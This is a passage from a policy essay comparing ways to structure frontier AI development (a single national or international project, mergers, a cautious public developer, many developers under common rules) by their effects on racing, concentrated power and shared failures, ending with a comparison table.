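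Forethought concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because of this concentration of power, but is very unsure. The conclusion depends partly on its researchers' estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which is lower than many others' estimates. Suppose a single project cut the risk of losing control of AI by a fifth but added three percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control starts at 10%, the project lowers it by two points, which is less than the three points it adds to the risk of dictatorship. If it starts at 30%, the project lowers it by six points, and centralising is the better choice.

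### Comparison and shared faults

A single project would also have no rivals to be compared with. In the Vals AI test, OpenAI's models never made Claude's mistake of marking an Iranian school as a military target. Without that comparison, Anthropic's customers might have thought the error was unavoidable. Rivals have a reason to look for each other's faults and, as Forethought points out, to publish safety research to appear more responsible. But they will compete on safety itself only where customers want it and can tell which product is safer.

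These benefits shrink when developers are alike. Four of them had the same accident in 2026 through a shared testing company, and they also share a chip manufacturer and many training methods. If each of five developers has a 4% chance a year of having to withdraw its models because of a serious flaw, and three of those four percentage points come from shared methods, there is still about a 3% chance that all five must withdraw their models at the same time, so a hospital that kept a second supplier in reserve would gain very little.

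In Choi and colleagues' model, developers are also more tempted to launch early when they are more alike, so a field of near-identical developers could have most of the disadvantages of competition and few of its benefits.

Sharma (2026) warns in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that one company's failure could spread through the industry because large technology companies also own stakes in one another. If AI companies resemble the smaller airlines in Rose's study, a financial crisis could make the surviving companies less safe.

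Merging developers would make these shared faults worse, since every user would depend on the same models. Governments could do more to limit the faults by buying models from suppliers that use different methods and having different organisations test those models.

### Many developers, common rules

Common rules could reduce racing without putting one organisation in charge. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes controlling when American developers may build AI above a specified level of capability. If the rule held all of them back equally, none would lose ground to a domestic rival by waiting. OpenAI agrees in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single lab should decide the pace and that democratic governments should set the rules. Outside testing also has wide support. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman and Musk praised a proposal by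 Hassabis, and quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark as saying that everyone at the frontier now agrees on third-party tests.

Forethought describes a hybrid in which a central project would do only pretraining and safety testing, and private companies would adapt its models and sell them. This would keep some competition and limit the central project's power, but a flaw in the shared models could end up in every company's product.

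Regulating only the largest developers is one answer to the charge that such rules protect large firms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) aims its proposal at the most advanced systems, which it says come from five to ten American firms. But if small firms can cheaply match last year's best model, exempting them would let them build the same dangerous capability a little later, without regulation. Rules based on capability would cover these firms too, and a public body could pay for their tests.

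Large companies that ask for regulation may have better motives than their critics suppose. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that firms may support common rules because those rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company could want both relief from that pressure and protection from newcomers.

National rules, like a national project, can't stop a race between countries. Rendall and colleagues note that a race is much harder to regulate when it extends beyond a single state. But national rules are probably less provocative than a national project, because a testing requirement doesn't look like a national effort to win.

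### How the proposals compare

The entries below are judgements based on this evidence, and assume that each proposal works roughly as its supporters intend.

| Proposal | Racing | Misuse of concentrated power | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers or a cap | Less among the remaining firms, but followers can catch up | More likely, with fewer rivals to object | More likely, with fewer separate methods |
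| One national project | Ends between domestic companies, may intensify with China | Most likely, unless courts, legislators and outside auditors have real power over it | Very likely to affect everyone who depends on it |
| One international project | Falls most if every capable state joins | A serious danger, though states could check one another | Very likely to affect every member |
| Cautious public developer | Falls somewhat if it is near the frontier | Little change | Less likely if it uses different methods |
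| Many developers under common rules | Falls at home, changes little abroad | Less likely while no developer has a long lead | Less likely only if methods, testers and suppliers differ |
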